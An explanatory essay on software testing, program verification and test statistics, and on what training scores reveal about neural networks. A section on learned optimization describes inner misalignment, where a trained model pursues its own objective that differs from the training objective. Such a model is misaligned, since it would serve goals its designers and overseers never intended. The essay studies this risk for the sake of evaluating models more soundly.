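# Software testing, program verification and what a training score shows about a learned model

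## Tests, proofs, scores and training

Software testing means running a program on chosen inputs and judging the results. Program verification means proving, by reasoning about the program itself, that it behaves acceptably on every permitted input. Computer scientists have argued since at least the late 1960s about how much testing can achieve without verification, and the same question now applies to machine learning. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets the many numbers inside a neural network, adjusting them until the network's outputs score well. Engineers then judge the finished network largely by further scores, which resembles accepting a program because it passes its tests.

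### One program, three tests and a proof

A specification states what a program must do on every permitted input. A person understands the instruction "report the larger of two integers, x and y, as m", but a proof needs a more exact statement. Dijkstra (1975), in *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs*, wrote this requirement as a formula with three parts: m = x or m = y; m ≥ x; and m ≥ y. The first part is easy to overlook, but without it a program could return one million for the pair (3, 5) and still satisfy the other two.

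A test suite is a finite set of inputs, each with a way to judge whether the program's output is acceptable.

| x | y | Stored answer |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |

The oracle is whatever does the judging, in this case the column of stored answers. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues) defines a test oracle more broadly, as a function that accepts or rejects a program's behaviour and may give no verdict on some inputs. An oracle can also return a probability between 0 and 1. Where no automatic oracle is adequate, the judge is a person with informal knowledge of what the program is for. For comparison, the paper adds a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer. Barr, Harman and colleagues think this oracle is unknowable in all but the most trivial cases, and finding the larger of two integers is one of those cases.

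Now consider this program, which sets m to zero and then raises it whenever it meets a bigger number:

```
m := 0
if x > m then m := x
if y > m then m := y
```

The program passes all three tests. Given (−3, −8), however, it reports 0, which is neither input. The fault appears only when both inputs are negative, which is true of a quarter of all pairs of 32-bit integers, but the suite has no negative numbers. Dijkstra argued in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence. With a weak oracle that checked only whether m ≥ x and m ≥ y, even adding (−3, −8) to the suite would not expose the fault, because the oracle would accept 0 as the answer.

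Dijkstra's own program looks like this:

```
if  x ≥ y  →  m := x
[]  y ≥ x  →  m := y
fi
```

Each line pairs a condition with an action, and the machine carries out one action whose condition is true. If both conditions are true, it may carry out either action. The proof that the program is correct has a part for each case.

If the first line runs, then x ≥ y and m now equals x. Substituting x for m in the specification gives three conditions: (x = x or x = y), x ≥ x, and x ≥ y. The first two are true of any numbers, and the third is the condition that let the line run. If the second line runs instead, the same argument works with x and y exchanged. The program would fail if neither line's condition held, so the proof must also show that at least one always does. This is true because, of any two integers, either one is larger or they are equal. *SE 504 Two Examples of Deriving Selection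 Commands*, a page of course notes from the University of Scranton, contains every step, including this last one.

Dijkstra actually derived the program from the proof. He started from the specification, asked when the action m := x would satisfy it, simplified the answer to x ≥ y, and made that the condition for running the action.

The argument covers all 2⁶⁴ pairs of 32-bit integers in a few sentences without running anything, though it does need the program's text. Applied to the faulty program, the same method fails where it should, in the case where neither input is above zero. There m stays at 0, so the specification requires that 0 = x or 0 = y, and nothing in the program ensures this. Verification, in the strict sense, is a proof of this kind, from the program's text, that the program meets its specification on all permitted inputs. Software engineers often use the word more loosely.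 SWEBOK's *Chapter 4*, part of a standard guide to software engineering, defines testing as a "dynamic verification" on a finite set of cases.

A tester can also use the program's text. In *Software Unit Test Coverage and Adequacy*, Zhu, Hall and May distinguish black-box testing, which assumes no knowledge of how the program works, from white-box testing, in which the tester can see those details. A white-box tester who read the faulty program would notice the zero and try some negative numbers. But the tester would still be trying a finite list of inputs, and someone or something would have to check each output against the specification.

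Dijkstra did not care how ties were handled, but most programming languages would force a choice between "if x ≥ y then x, else y" and "if x > y then x, else y". These two programs give the same output on every input, so no test of outputs could tell them apart. They share all of their behavioural properties, which depend only on which outputs follow from which inputs. They differ in an internal property, which is a fact about how a program produces its output. When the numbers are equal, the first program copies x and the second copies y. This difference is pedantic with two integers, but internal differences may matter in a large neural network.

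### How training produces a model

A neural network consists of a fixed plan of arithmetic, the architecture, and a set of adjustable numbers, the weights. The smallest possible example has a single weight, w, and computes

output = w·x + (1 − w)·y.

Let the training data be the pair (5, 3) with the right answer 5. The network's output is then 3 + 2w. The loss is a number that measures how bad the output is, and a common choice is the square of the error, which comes to 4(w − 1)². Gradient descent, the usual training method, computes how fast the loss changes as each weight changes and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers it:

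new w = w − (step size) × (slope of the loss at w).

The slope here is 8(w − 1). If w starts at 0.5 and the step size is 0.1, the slope is −4, so the first step moves w to 0.9. The slope there is −0.8, so the second step moves w to 0.98. These two steps reduce the loss from 1 to 0.04 and then to 0.0016. With further steps, w approaches 1 and the loss approaches 0.

At w = 1 the network has a perfect score, but it always outputs the first number, so it outputs 3 for (3, 5). Nobody chose that rule. Training arrived at it because it reduced the loss on the training data to zero. Adding (3, 5) to the data would reveal the problem but not fix it, because no single value of w works for both pairs. The best compromise, w = 0.5, outputs 4 for each. The architecture limits which computations training can reach, and the data and the loss determine which of those score well.

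Real networks differ from this in size and arrangement, but the loop is the same. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 networks, each from a different random seed, to output the largest of four integers between 0 and 63. These are in effect learned counterparts of Dijkstra's program. Each is a very small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, with 8,320 weights. There are only 64⁴ possible inputs, about 16.8 million, so every one can be run. Over all of them, the networks were right 99.92% of the time on average, which leaves roughly 13,000 wrong answers per network.

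Gross and colleagues then worked out from the weights how the networks do it. A network gives each of the four numbers a share of its attention, about 3.4 times greater for each step up in size, and then copies out the number with the largest share, without any explicit "if x ≥ y" comparison. The copying is dependable for numbers above about 7 and less so below. A low number can be the answer only when all four are low, and four numbers of 6 or less occur in about one input in 7,000, so this weakness barely lowers the score.

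*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term "base optimizer" for the training procedure that searches for a high-scoring model, usually some form of gradient descent. The "learned algorithm" is the computation that the resulting model carries out. In the toy case, this is "report the first number", and in the networks of Gross and colleagues, it is "attend to the largest and copy it". The base optimizer works on the loss, which depends on the model's outputs. Training is score-only when its only criterion is a number computed from those outputs. Hubinger and colleagues note that much actual training departs from this a little, for instance by penalizing large weights, but they call such selection on internal structure "usually very coarse".

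### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger and colleagues were mainly concerned with learned models that are themselves optimizers. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that do well on an objective represented inside it. A chess program that looks ahead through possible moves is an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but is not an optimizer, because it runs no search; its designer did the searching. Whether a system is an optimizer therefore depends on its internal workings. When a base optimizer produces a model that is itself an optimizer, they call the model a mesa-optimizer, from a Greek word for "below", to pair with "meta". Its own objective, which no programmer wrote down, is the mesa-objective.

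This makes room for two separate mismatches. Outer alignment is agreement between the objective used in training and what the designers intended. Inner alignment is agreement between the objective that the model pursues, if it pursues one, and the objective used in training. An agent that learns in mazes where every door is red, for example, may come to seek doors or to seek red things. Hubinger and colleagues put the source of the second mismatch in two lines:

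θ* = the weights θ that maximize the expected value of O_base(π_θ), where

π_θ = the policy π that maximizes the expected value of O_mesa(π | θ).

A policy is a rule for what to do in each situation, O_base is the training objective, and O_mesa is the model's own objective, or mesa-objective. The second line makes the simplifying assumption that the model finds the best policy according to O_mesa. The base optimizer chooses the weights based on the policy's score, so O_mesa affects that choice only through the policy. Two mesa-objectives that lead to the same policy on the training data therefore receive the same score.

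The weak oracle did not check that m was one of the two inputs. This is the software version of an outer alignment failure, because the program passed a check that did not capture what people wanted. Inner alignment has no such easy counterpart in software. The one-weight network that reports the first number generalizes badly, but it is not misaligned in the inner sense because it does not pursue a goal. Hubinger and colleagues described their work as speculative and observed that, without a precise general definition of "optimizer", it is hard to tell whether a given model is one.

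### Two jobs for one number

The comparison between software and machine learning can now go into a table.

| In software | In machine learning | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Program text | Weights, together with the architecture | People write program text for other people to read; nobody composed the weights |
| Specification | Designers' intention | Much of the intention stays unwritten |
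| Test suite | Scored data | Training data shape the model as well as testing it |
| Oracle | Loss or reward function | A stored answer gives pass or fail; a loss gives a degree |
| Programmer | Base optimizer | A programmer can know the intention; gradient descent works from the loss |
| Passing every test | A high score | One failed test can reject a program; a model that is right 99.92% of the time counts as a success |
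| Verification | A proof from the weights | Gross and colleagues prove a minimum accuracy, not correctness on every input |

*Software 2.0* (Karpathy, 2017) draws the correspondence differently. It likens the dataset and the architecture to source code, training to compiling (automatically translating source code into a form that a machine can run), and the final network to the compiled result. The table instead matches the data to tests. Both comparisons are right, because training data do both jobs. Simon Willison's Weblog (2025) quotes a later passage in which Karpathy calls "verifiability" the feature that best predicts which tasks AI will learn to do well. Here the word doesn't involve proof and means that a model can attempt a task many times and receive an automatic score each time.

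A score has two uses that are easy to confuse. During training, the base optimizer keeps the changes to the weights that improve the score. Afterwards, people treat a score as evidence about what the finished model will do. Ordinary software development keeps these uses partly separate. A programmer usually writes the program from an understanding of the problem, so there is some reason to think it is right before any tests are run to check it. Programmers who patch their code until the tests pass lose some of that separation. In score-only training, the optimizer selects changes using the score alone.

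A good score is weaker evidence of a program's ability when the score was used to choose the program. If 1,024 programs answer the same ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin, on average one will get all ten right. That program still has only a one-half chance of getting an eleventh question right. If someone had named it before the test, its perfect score would have been good evidence that it was not guessing, because a guesser gets all ten right only once in 1,024 tries on average. Gradient descent is a far better search method than picking among random guessers, and trained networks often do well on new data, but the score used to select a model still tends to overstate its ability for the same reason. Machine-learning researchers therefore hold out test data that play no part in building or selecting the model. The data remain held out only as long as nobody uses the test results to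 choose between models.

What can someone conclude from a high score about a model's behaviour on untested inputs, and about the algorithm inside it? Answering the first question may not answer the second. Gross and colleagues could run every possible input through networks that find the largest of four integers, but they still had to examine the weights to learn that the networks worked by attending and copying, because the complete list of right and wrong answers did not reveal this.

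## Why passing tests does not prove a program correct

Most programs have too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Dijkstra begins his argument against relying on tests with a circuit that does simple arithmetic but has far too many inputs to test every one.

### The multiplier

In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Dijkstra asked how anyone could know that a circuit for multiplying two 27-bit integers worked. The circuit was part of a computer at his university in Eindhoven. Each integer has 2²⁷ possible values, so there are 2⁵⁴ possible multiplications, or about 18 million billion. Each multiplication took tens of microseconds, so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

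The circuit would compute only a tiny fraction of those products in its working life, but its users do not know in advance which ones they will need. A programmer who writes x × y wants the product whatever the two numbers turn out to be, and can ignore their particular values only if the circuit is right for every pair.

Suppose that testers treat the circuit as a black box, trying a sample of pairs and checking the answers. Any sample they have time for is a negligible part of 2⁵⁴, and the errors may be concentrated in a small class of inputs. If the circuit went wrong only when the first number was 134,217,727, the largest that fits in 27 bits, it would get about 134 million multiplications wrong, but a million random tests would miss all of them more than 99% of the time. The division circuit of Intel's Pentium processor had an error that affected only certain rare pairs of numbers. It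 led to a recall in 1994 that cost the company about $475 million.

Dijkstra concluded that nobody can convincingly show that such a mechanism is correct while treating it as a black box, so engineers have to use its internal structure. A multiplier, for example, can be built from many copies of a small circuit that adds three bits. That circuit has only eight possible inputs, so an engineer can check them all and then prove that the copies multiply when connected in the right way.

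The main conclusion of this discussion is that how firmly anyone can establish a program's correctness depends on how the program is built as well as on what it does. If programmers must demonstrate that their programs are correct, they have to write programs for which a demonstration is feasible. The famous sentence that testing can reveal bugs but never their absence appears at the end of the discussion as a corollary, though people often quote it as a complaint about testing.

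The numbers in the example are out of date. A processor core that does a billion multiplications per second could run all 2⁵⁴ cases in about 208 days, and a thousand cores could do it in about five hours. But processors now multiply 64-bit integers, which makes 2¹²⁸ cases, and a million such cores would need about ten million billion years to run them. Adding one bit to each number quadruples the number of cases.

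### Large programs

Dijkstra's real concern was with large programs. If a program has N components and each is correct with probability p, then the chance that the whole program is correct is roughly

P = pᴺ.

If each component is correct with probability p = 0.99, a program of 100 components has a 37% chance of being correct, and a program of 1,000 components has a chance of about 1 in 23,000. For a 90% chance with 1,000 components, p would have to be about 0.9999. Dijkstra added in *Structured programming* (1969) that grouping the components into larger ones does not help, because two halves that are each correct with probability pᴺᐟ² still multiply to pᴺ.

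The formula pᴺ assumes that faults in different components are independent. They may not be, for instance if one misunderstanding of the task affects many components. Faults then cluster, and the chance that there are none is higher than pᴺ. Still, if every component has to be right, the program cannot be more likely to be correct than its least dependable component.

*Structured programming* also calculates how much reasoning good structure saves. A program with N if-statements in a row, each choosing between two actions, has 2ᴺ routes through it. Following each route takes N steps, so following all of them takes N × 2ᴺ. A reader can instead work out the overall effect of each if-statement in two steps, one for each action, and then combine the N effects in N more steps, for a total of 3N. For 20 if-statements, that is 60 steps instead of about 21 million. This only works when each statement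 has an overall effect that someone can describe briefly, which is why Dijkstra wanted programmers to have the proof in mind while writing the program.

### When passing tests is a proof

The "never" in the slogan is false if taken literally. Hillel Wayne, in *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, lists three exceptions. Testers can try every input if there are few enough. They can limit their claim to the inputs they tried. Or they can divide the inputs into groups, prove that if the program is right for one input in a group it is right for the whole group, and test one input from each. All three require a correct oracle and a program that always gives the same output for the same input.

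The idea of letting a few inputs stand for many has a theory behind it. Goodenough and Gerhart (1975), in *Toward a theory of test data selection*, proved that properly chosen tests can demonstrate the absence of errors. Their theorem is about test criteria, which are rules that determine whether a set of tests is good enough. "Include at least one pair of negative numbers" is a criterion, and many different sets of tests meet it. The theorem depends on two properties, which Bougé (1985), in *A Contribution to the Theory of Program Testing*, writes out in formal logic. In words, they are:

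- A criterion is **reliable** for a program if all the test sets that meet it give the same verdict. The program passes every one of them, or it fails every one.
- A criterion is **valid** for a program if, whenever the program is wrong on some input, at least one test set that meets the criterion will make it fail.

The faulty program for finding the larger of two integers, which is wrong exactly when both numbers are negative, shows the difference.

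| Criterion | What happens to the faulty program | Reliable? | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any three pairs of positive numbers | It always passes | Yes | No |
| Any three pairs at all | It passes or fails, depending on the pairs | No | Yes |
| At least one pair for each combination of signs | It always fails | Yes | Yes |

"Reliable" has an odd meaning here, since testing only positive numbers is reliable but useless. Together, though, reliability and validity are enough to prove a program correct. Suppose a program passes one test set that meets a reliable and valid criterion, but is wrong on some input. It must fail some other test set that meets the criterion, because the criterion is valid. It must then fail all such test sets, because the criterion is reliable. But this contradicts the fact that it passed one, so the program is correct.

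Bougé points out that this makes testing a special kind of proof. One part is proving that the criterion has the two properties, and the other, usually easier, part is running the tests.

Common rules of thumb for thorough testing do not have both properties. A single test, (3, 5), runs every statement in the faulty program. The program's two if-statements create four possible paths, and the pairs (3, 5), (5, 3), (−1, 4) and (0, 0) cover them all. The program passes all four tests, because zero happens to be the right answer for (0, 0). A tester who tried (−3, −8) instead of (0, 0) would cover the same paths and find the fault. Goodenough and Gerhart gave other examples showing that exercising every statement, condition or path is not usually enough. *Program Testing Complexity and Test Criteria* (1980) reached the same conclusion even for very restricted classes of programs.

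In their survey, Zhu and colleagues credit *Theories of Program Testing and the Application of Revealing Subdomains* (Weyuker and Ostrand, 1980) with showing that reliability and validity are not independent. For any given program, every criterion has at least one of the two. If a criterion is not valid, the program has an error but passes every test set that meets the criterion. The verdicts therefore all agree, which makes the criterion reliable.

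The definitions also make it hard to know that a criterion has both properties. Every criterion has both if the program is correct, but if the program is wrong, a criterion has both only if every test set it allows exposes an error. A tester who doesn't yet know whether the program is correct must therefore know a lot about where its errors could be. That knowledge can become outdated when the program changes. Suppose a programmer tries to repair the faulty program by starting m at −1,000 instead of zero. The program is now wrong only when both numbers are below −1,000. Testing one pair for each combination of signs was reliable before the change, but now the verdict depends on which negative numbers the tester picks.

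According to Bougé, Weyuker and Ostrand wanted instead to divide the input domain into uniform subdomains, where the program is either right on every input or wrong on every input. One test per subdomain is then enough. For the original faulty program, the pairs of negative numbers form a uniform subdomain, but the pairs that follow the same path as (0, 0) do not, because they include (−3, −8). Bougé stresses that finitely many passed tests cannot support a conclusion about infinitely many inputs unless the tester first assumes something about all of those inputs, such as uniformity.

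### Howden's theorem

*Reliability of the Path Analysis Testing Strategy* (Howden, 1976) proved that no effective strategy, meaning one that a computer could carry out, produces a reliable set of tests for every program. A set of tests is reliable for a program if it reveals an error whenever the program is incorrect. Every program has a reliable set, often a very small one, so the difficulty is in finding it. If the program is incorrect, one input on which it fails is enough, and if the program is correct, any set is reliable.

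Howden's result follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops or runs forever. For any program P, we can write a second program Q that takes a number n, runs P for n steps, and outputs 1 if P has stopped by then and 0 if it has not. If Q's specification is "always output 0", Q meets it exactly when P never stops. A strategy of the kind Howden ruled out would produce a finite, reliable set of tests for Q, and running those tests would show whether P ever stops. Since no procedure can do this for every P, no such strategy exists.

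The strategy in this argument can read the program's text, so access to the text does not by itself remove the problem. But the theorem is about all programs at once, and Howden also described particular classes of programs and errors for which testing every path is reliable.

### Why a few tests can be enough

The clearest examples of conclusive testing come from algebra. Suppose that a tester knows that the multiplier, whatever faults it may have, computes something of the form

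f(x, y) = a + bx + cy + dxy,

where a, b, c and d are unknown constants. Four tests are enough to find them:

- f(0, 0) = a
- f(1, 0) = a + b
- f(0, 1) = a + c
- f(1, 1) = a + b + c + d

If the circuit returns 0, 0, 0 and 1, then a, b and c are all 0 and d is 1. So f(x, y) = xy, and the circuit is correct for all 2⁵⁴ pairs. These four tests take a fraction of a millisecond, whereas testing every pair would take 10,000 years.

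Zhu and colleagues present the general theorem, also Howden's. Suppose that the required function and the program's function are both polynomials in n variables, with no variable raised to a power above k. If they agree on (k + 1)ⁿ suitably chosen inputs, they agree everywhere. With one variable, this holds because the difference between the two polynomials has degree at most k. Unless that difference is zero everywhere, it is zero at no more than k points, so polynomials that agree at k + 1 points are identical. Howden's *Theoretical and Empirical Studies of Program Testing* (1978) describes more broadly when tests can formally prove a program correct.

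This argument depends almost entirely on the assumption about the circuit's form. A circuit that goes wrong only when the first number is 134,217,727 does not have that form, yet it would pass all four tests. More black-box testing could not establish the form, because for any practical number of tests, some circuit without it would pass them all. Reading the program can establish it, though. A program that contains only additions, subtractions and one multiplication, with no branches or loops, cannot compute anything above degree two, so nine tests are enough (k = 2 and n = 2). Someone who reads such a program and then runs the nine tests has proved what it does for every pair of numbers, as long as no result is too big for the machine to store.

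Zhu and colleagues give an example closer to everyday programming, a program that calculates invoices. A company sells product X for £5 and product Y for £10. It takes 5% off orders above £200 and 20% off orders above £1,000, and gives a further 10% off for more than thirty Xs. A small order of x Xs and y Ys earns no discount, so it should cost 5x + 10y pounds. The number of tests needed for small orders depends on what the tester already knows about the program's formula.

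| Form that the tester assumes | Tests that are then enough | Faulty formula that passes them but lacks the form |
|---|---|---|
| ax + by | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 4x + 9y + 1 |
| ax + by + c | The same two and (0, 0) | 5x + 10y + xy |
| ax + by + c + dxy | The same three and (1, 1) | 5x + 10y + x(x − 1) |

Zhu and colleagues make the assumption in the first row, so they need only two tests. More generally, Bernot (1992) explains in *A Theory of Test Selection from Formal Specifications* that such assumptions express the gap between passing the tests and being correct, and that the number of tests needed depends on how strong the assumptions are.

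None of these tests would reveal a mistake about where a discount begins. A program that took 5% off an order of exactly £200 would charge £190 for twenty Ys, but the correct amount for every smaller order. Testers therefore also try inputs on each boundary and just beyond it.

Le Métayer, Nicolas and Ridoux (2000), in *Verification by Testing for Recursive Program Schemes*, extended the idea from polynomials to programs that call themselves. In one example, they check whether a program that reverses a list always returns a list of the same length. From the program's text they derive a simpler program that tracks only lengths. Its form places it in a class of functions where any two different members give different values for at least one of the inputs 0, 1, 2 and 3. Running the original program on four lists, with lengths 0 to 3, is therefore enough to determine whether it preserves the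 length of every list. These tests don't show that the program reverses lists correctly, since a program that returned every list unchanged would also pass.

### Counting prompts

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the number of possible prompts that are exactly 100 tokens long is

100,000¹⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰.

The multiplier had only about 10¹⁶ cases. Most of these 100-token prompts are gibberish, but if just ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10¹⁰⁰ sensible prompts, and current models accept far longer ones. Models also usually generate their output partly at random, so one good answer does not show that the model will always answer that prompt well.

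Dijkstra's point about products also applies to language models, because nobody knows in advance which prompts people will send. But while a multiplier has to be right every time, many uses of a language model can tolerate occasional mistakes, and for those an estimate of the failure rate may be enough. The black-box argument matters most where one failure could do serious harm.

For the one-weight network that computes w·x + (1 − w)·y, the known architecture serves the same purpose as the degree bound, because it fixes the form of the function and leaves only w unknown. If the network outputs 5 for (5, 3), then w must be 1, so this single test determines what the network will output for every pair of numbers.

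Larger architectures also limit what a network can compute, but the limit is much less useful. A computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits, so a given architecture can produce only finitely many functions. *Finiteness and Bounds of Complete Test Point Sets for Program Verification* (1976), a report from Virginia Tech, proves that if two programs both belong to a known finite set, finitely many tests can settle whether they are equivalent. The expected number of tests is at most the logarithm of the size of the set. At 32 bits each, the 8,320 weights in one of Gross and colleagues' networks have 2²⁶⁶²⁴⁰ possible settings. Taking the logarithm in base 2 gives a bound of 266,240 tests, far fewer than the 16.8 million possible inputs.

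The logarithm bounds only the expected number of tests, and some sets need far more. For example, a set could contain one model that answers every 100-token prompt safely and, for each of the 10⁵⁰⁰ prompts, another model that answers unsafely on that prompt alone. The logarithm of the size of this set is only about 1,661, but a tester would have to try every prompt to confirm that a model is the safe one. Knowing the architecture and the number of bits does not rule out models that differ from the safe one on a single prompt. A tester would also have to work out which inputs distinguish the possible settings of the weights, and one of those settings would have to meet the specification exactly.

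The arithmetic inside networks gives a different kind of bound. Many networks use units that behave like if-statements, outputting zero when their input is negative and passing it on unchanged when it is positive. In a network made only of such units and weighted sums, the output is a linear function of the input for each pattern of units on and off, much as the invoice program uses one simple formula for each kind of order. A few tests for each pattern would then be enough to find its formula. But N units have up to 2ᴺ patterns, or about 10³⁰¹ for 1,000 units, though many may never occur. Dijkstra avoided the same growth in the number of cases by working out what each if-statement achieved. Programmers can make this easy by giving each if-statement a separate purpose, but nobody did this for the units in a trained network. Transformers also contain attention steps, which do not reduce to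 linear pieces in this way.

Grouping prompts by the path they take through the code does not work either. A plain transformer performs the same sequence of operations for every prompt of a given length, so one prompt runs every line and all prompts of that length fall into a single group. If the model gets some of them right and others wrong, the group is not uniform.

People who conclude from a benchmark that a model can handle a certain kind of question are assuming something like uniformity. For ordinary software, a proof about the program's text may justify such an assumption. So may, more loosely, the competent programmer hypothesis, which holds that programmers usually write programs that are close to correct. Trained networks often get new inputs right, so some regularity must connect the tested inputs to the others. But for large language models, no known result describes that regularity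 precisely enough for a finite set of passed tests to prove anything about the remaining prompts.

Gross and colleagues proved a minimum accuracy for their small networks without running every input, using an attend-and-copy structure they found in the weights. But they had to find that structure after training, and it held only approximately.

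## What a run of passed tests does support

A run of passed tests can show that a program rarely fails, but it cannot prove the program correct without some assumption about the untested inputs. The number of tests needed depends on how rare the failures have to be, not on the number of possible inputs.

### The zero-failure bound

Suppose that a program fails on a fraction p of the inputs it meets in use. If testers draw n inputs at random from that same use, the chance that the program passes every test is

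(1 − p)ⁿ.

To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 0.05 and take logarithms:

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a program's true failure rate were above 3/n, it would have less than a 5% chance of passing all n tests. Statisticians therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, that bound is 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the bound is 4.6/n.

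The bound is the same for Dijkstra's multiplier, with its 2⁵⁴ cases, as for a language model with 10⁵⁰⁰ possible prompts. This is consistent with his argument against black-box testing. A multiplier that goes wrong for a single value of its first number would almost certainly pass 3,000 tests, and its failure rate is indeed below 0.1%, but a circuit like this must never fail.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a modern version of the black-box argument. One classifier outputs 1 for numbers above 0.04, and another outputs 1 for numbers above 0.06. Only inputs between those values distinguish them, and any finite list of tests might miss that gap. But if testers draw numbers uniformly between 0 and 1, about 150 draws have a 95% chance of including at least one in the gap. Moving the thresholds closer together would make the classifiers harder to distinguish, but they would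 also disagree less often. Agarwal's theorem rules out a certificate that is never wrong, whereas the zero-failure bound allows a 5% risk of a misleading run of passes.

How low the bound needs to be depends on how much people use the system. At a billion uses a day, a failure rate of 0.1% means a million daily failures. A rate of one in a million still means about 1,000, and it takes about three million tests without a failure to bound the rate at that level.

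### Failure rates too low to test

A 95% confidence bound is not a 95% probability that the failure rate is low, because that probability also depends on what the testers had reason to believe beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, included prior belief in the calculation. For an observer who starts out knowing nothing about the failure rate, they found that a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a chance of

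t₀ / (t₀ + t)

of running for another t hours without failing. After 190 clean hours, for example, there is a 95% chance of ten more.

The same formula implies that safety-critical software would need impractically long tests. A commonly quoted requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. A program has even odds of running for another 10⁹ hours without failing only after it has already run for 10⁹ hours, or about 114,000 years, without failing. An observer with strong prior beliefs could accept less testing, but the conclusion would then rest mostly on those beliefs. In one of Littlewood and Strigini's examples, someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but tests for only a thousand, has to believe the million-hour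 figure before testing begins.

That same year, Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* reached a similar conclusion for a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per ten-hour flight. A system that just met the target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before failing. Testing ten copies at once would reduce the expected wait for a first failure to 114,155 years, and testing 10,000 would reduce it to 114 years. Fault-tolerant flight computers were so expensive that testers could rarely afford more than ten.

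Butler and Finelli also considered two shortcuts. One is to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. But the remaining bugs take longer and longer to find. Littlewood and Strigini report that, for one command-and-control system, the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated mean time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

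The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority output. If each version failed on one input in a million, independently of the others, two would fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict, because some inputs are hard for every team. To show that shared failures are rare enough, testers would have to test for them directly, which takes as long as testing a single ultra-reliable program.

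These calculations are in hours because flight software has to respond to a constant stream of inputs. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing it to the same standard takes only 1.32 years. Language models are closer to this case because they answer separate prompts. A company can also run many copies at once, so three million tests may be practical.

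In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier argument and observed that cheaper computing had made much longer test runs feasible. This made it more important that the testing equipment and the oracle, which checks the outputs, be trustworthy. If there is one chance in a thousand that the oracle accepts everything, more passed tests will not remove that doubt. They also corrected readers who thought they had proposed a fixed limit on what testing can show, such as one failure in 10,000 uses. The limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it.

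### Hoare's explanation

Most software works, which is puzzling if testing is so limited. Tony Hoare, a pioneer of program proofs, took up this puzzle in a 1996 lecture, *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?* Professional programs were thought to contain between one and ten errors per thousand lines, and some systems had tens of millions of lines. Yet Hoare cited an analysis of several thousand deaths linked to dependence on computers, which attributed only about ten to software errors.

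Part of his answer was that bugs differ enormously in how often they cause trouble. He compared them to two populations of mosquitoes, one that bites immediately and one that hardly ever bites. Testing and early use expose the bugs that bite immediately, and programmers fix them. People also use even general-purpose software in predictable ways, so once the common paths work, users seldom take new ones.

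Hoare wrote that in a mature system, a typical newly found error might not be expected to occur again for 5,000 years. If users find a hundred such errors a year, the system must contain about half a million of them. Fixing every error as it appears would take a thousand years to reduce the error rate by 20%, even if no fix introduced a new error. A program can therefore contain many faults and still fail very rarely. Dijkstra's formula pᴺ gives the chance that a program has no faults. The zero-failure bound concerns how often the program fails, which most users care about more.

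Hoare also argued that the real value of a test is to check the methods and people that produced the program. A factory that finds a defective product looks for the cause on the production line. Similarly, if a program passes severe tests the first time, there is reason to trust its programmers' methods, including on the parts nobody tested. This is reasonable, but a good track record can show little when the standard is very high. Littlewood and Strigini had calculated that if a method has produced a sufficiently reliable system ten times out of ten, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed the next time is 11/12, or about 92%.

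Much of the rest was ordinary engineering caution. Programmers checked for errors that should have been impossible and arranged for systems to restart quickly after a failure. Programs that found and reset implausible records could lengthen the average time between crashes from hours to months. *How did software get so reliable without proof?* (2020), a blog post that borrows Hoare's title, objects that he left out the human operators who keep such systems running.

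Attackers are a more serious problem for this account. A gentle bug is harmless only until an attacker finds it and triggers it repeatedly. Another post with the same title, *How Did Software Get So Reliable Without Proof?*, describes software as stuck with a "deploy-and-patch model" and a market for exploits. Language models have the same weakness, because some users deliberately search for prompts that make the models misbehave.

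### From test scores to training scores

The zero-failure bound applies to a program that someone picked before seeing the test results. Learning theory extends it to a program picked because of them. Suppose there is a finite set of H candidate programs, fixed in advance, and that training chooses one that makes no errors on n random examples. Any particular candidate whose true error rate is above ε has less than an e^(−εn) chance of passing all n. The chance that at least one such candidate passes is therefore less than H × e^(−εn). Setting this to 0.05 gives

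ε ≈ (3 + ln H) / n.

The 3 is the same as before, and ln H corrects for having searched through H candidates. With 1,024 candidates and 3,000 examples, the bound is 0.33% instead of 0.1%. For the 1,024 coin-tossing programs and their ten questions, the bound is 99%, which rightly rules out almost nothing.

Training rarely gets every example right, so a more general version bounds the gap between the error rate on the training data and the true error rate on new examples of the same kind. With 95% confidence, for all H candidates at once,

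true error ≤ training error + √((3 + ln H) / 2n).

With 10,000 examples, the gap is at most about 2.2 percentage points for 1,024 candidates and 2.9 points for a million. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of H, searching through many more candidates raises it only slightly.

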